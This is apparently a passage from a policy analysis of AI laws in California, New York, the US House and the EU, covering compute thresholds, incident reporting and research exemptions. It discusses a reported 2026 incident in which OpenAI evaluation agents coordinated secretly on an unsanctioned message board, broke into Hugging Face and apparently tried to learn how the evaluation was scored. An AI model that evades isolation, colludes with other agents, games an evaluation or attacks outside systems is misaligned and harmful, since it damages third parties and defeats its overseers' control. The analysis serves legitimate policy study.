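Without a new law, the official in charge could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The official would also have to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, the official would have no power to fix the problem by regulation. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust its threshold as technology changes.

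### An evaluation that became an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

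The European Commission lets developers leave evaluation compute out of the total, so the compute behind a real attack might not count. The exclusion makes sense because the total is a rough measure of what a model can do, and running a test doesn't add to that. In the worked project, counting the evaluation would raise the EU figure from 10.6 to 11.2 and change nothing else. The exclusion also applies only to purely diagnostic work. If a developer trained its next model on private records of what the agents did, the compute that produced those records should count.

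The exclusion affects whether the law covers a provider but does not reduce a covered provider's duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission dates from the start of the main pretraining run. They must also report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as cyberattacks. A break-in during a test could violate the rules even though the test did not add to the compute total.

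California's law also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

The reporting rules are narrower. California's SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI designed the July evaluation to test hacking, so the exception might not apply to agents that secretly coordinated. It is debatable whether their conduct met the other conditions, and a developer could plausibly conclude that it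 had nothing to report under this definition.

The U.S. House bill would make loss of control reportable even if no one is injured. That is a clear improvement for cases like this one, since a state that waits for injuries will miss the early warnings. New York's original bill was also broader, because it included critical failures of technical controls that gave evidence of increased risk, but the 2026 amendments replaced that wording with California's.

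Kelley reports that Subramanyam responded to the break-in by seeking to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act. A containment rule would address the problem directly by requiring developers to keep test agents away from other people's computers. Meanwhile, California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

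### The dispute over research in the EU

European law may have a larger gap than the one in the compute count. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers evaluations of this kind. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

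The definition's plain wording supports the lawyers when a developer tests a wholly new model that it has never released. But the Commission's reading is hard to reconcile with a complete exemption. The Commission expects some developers to notify it before training is finished, and it says that duties apply from the start of pretraining. Those instructions would make little sense if the law did not apply until release.

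The exemption is even weaker for a new version of an existing product. The European Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. If the provider already sells one version, it would struggle to claim that an unreleased version from the same run had never reached the market. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if the provider uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells.

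A developer may mean to keep its agents in a closed laboratory during a test, but if they escape and break into an outside company, the break-in takes place in real-world conditions. A court would have to decide whether the developer's plan or the agents' conduct determines what kind of test it was. If the plan determines this, a developer could run its most dangerous evaluations on a newly pretrained model before any of the Act's systemic-risk duties applied.
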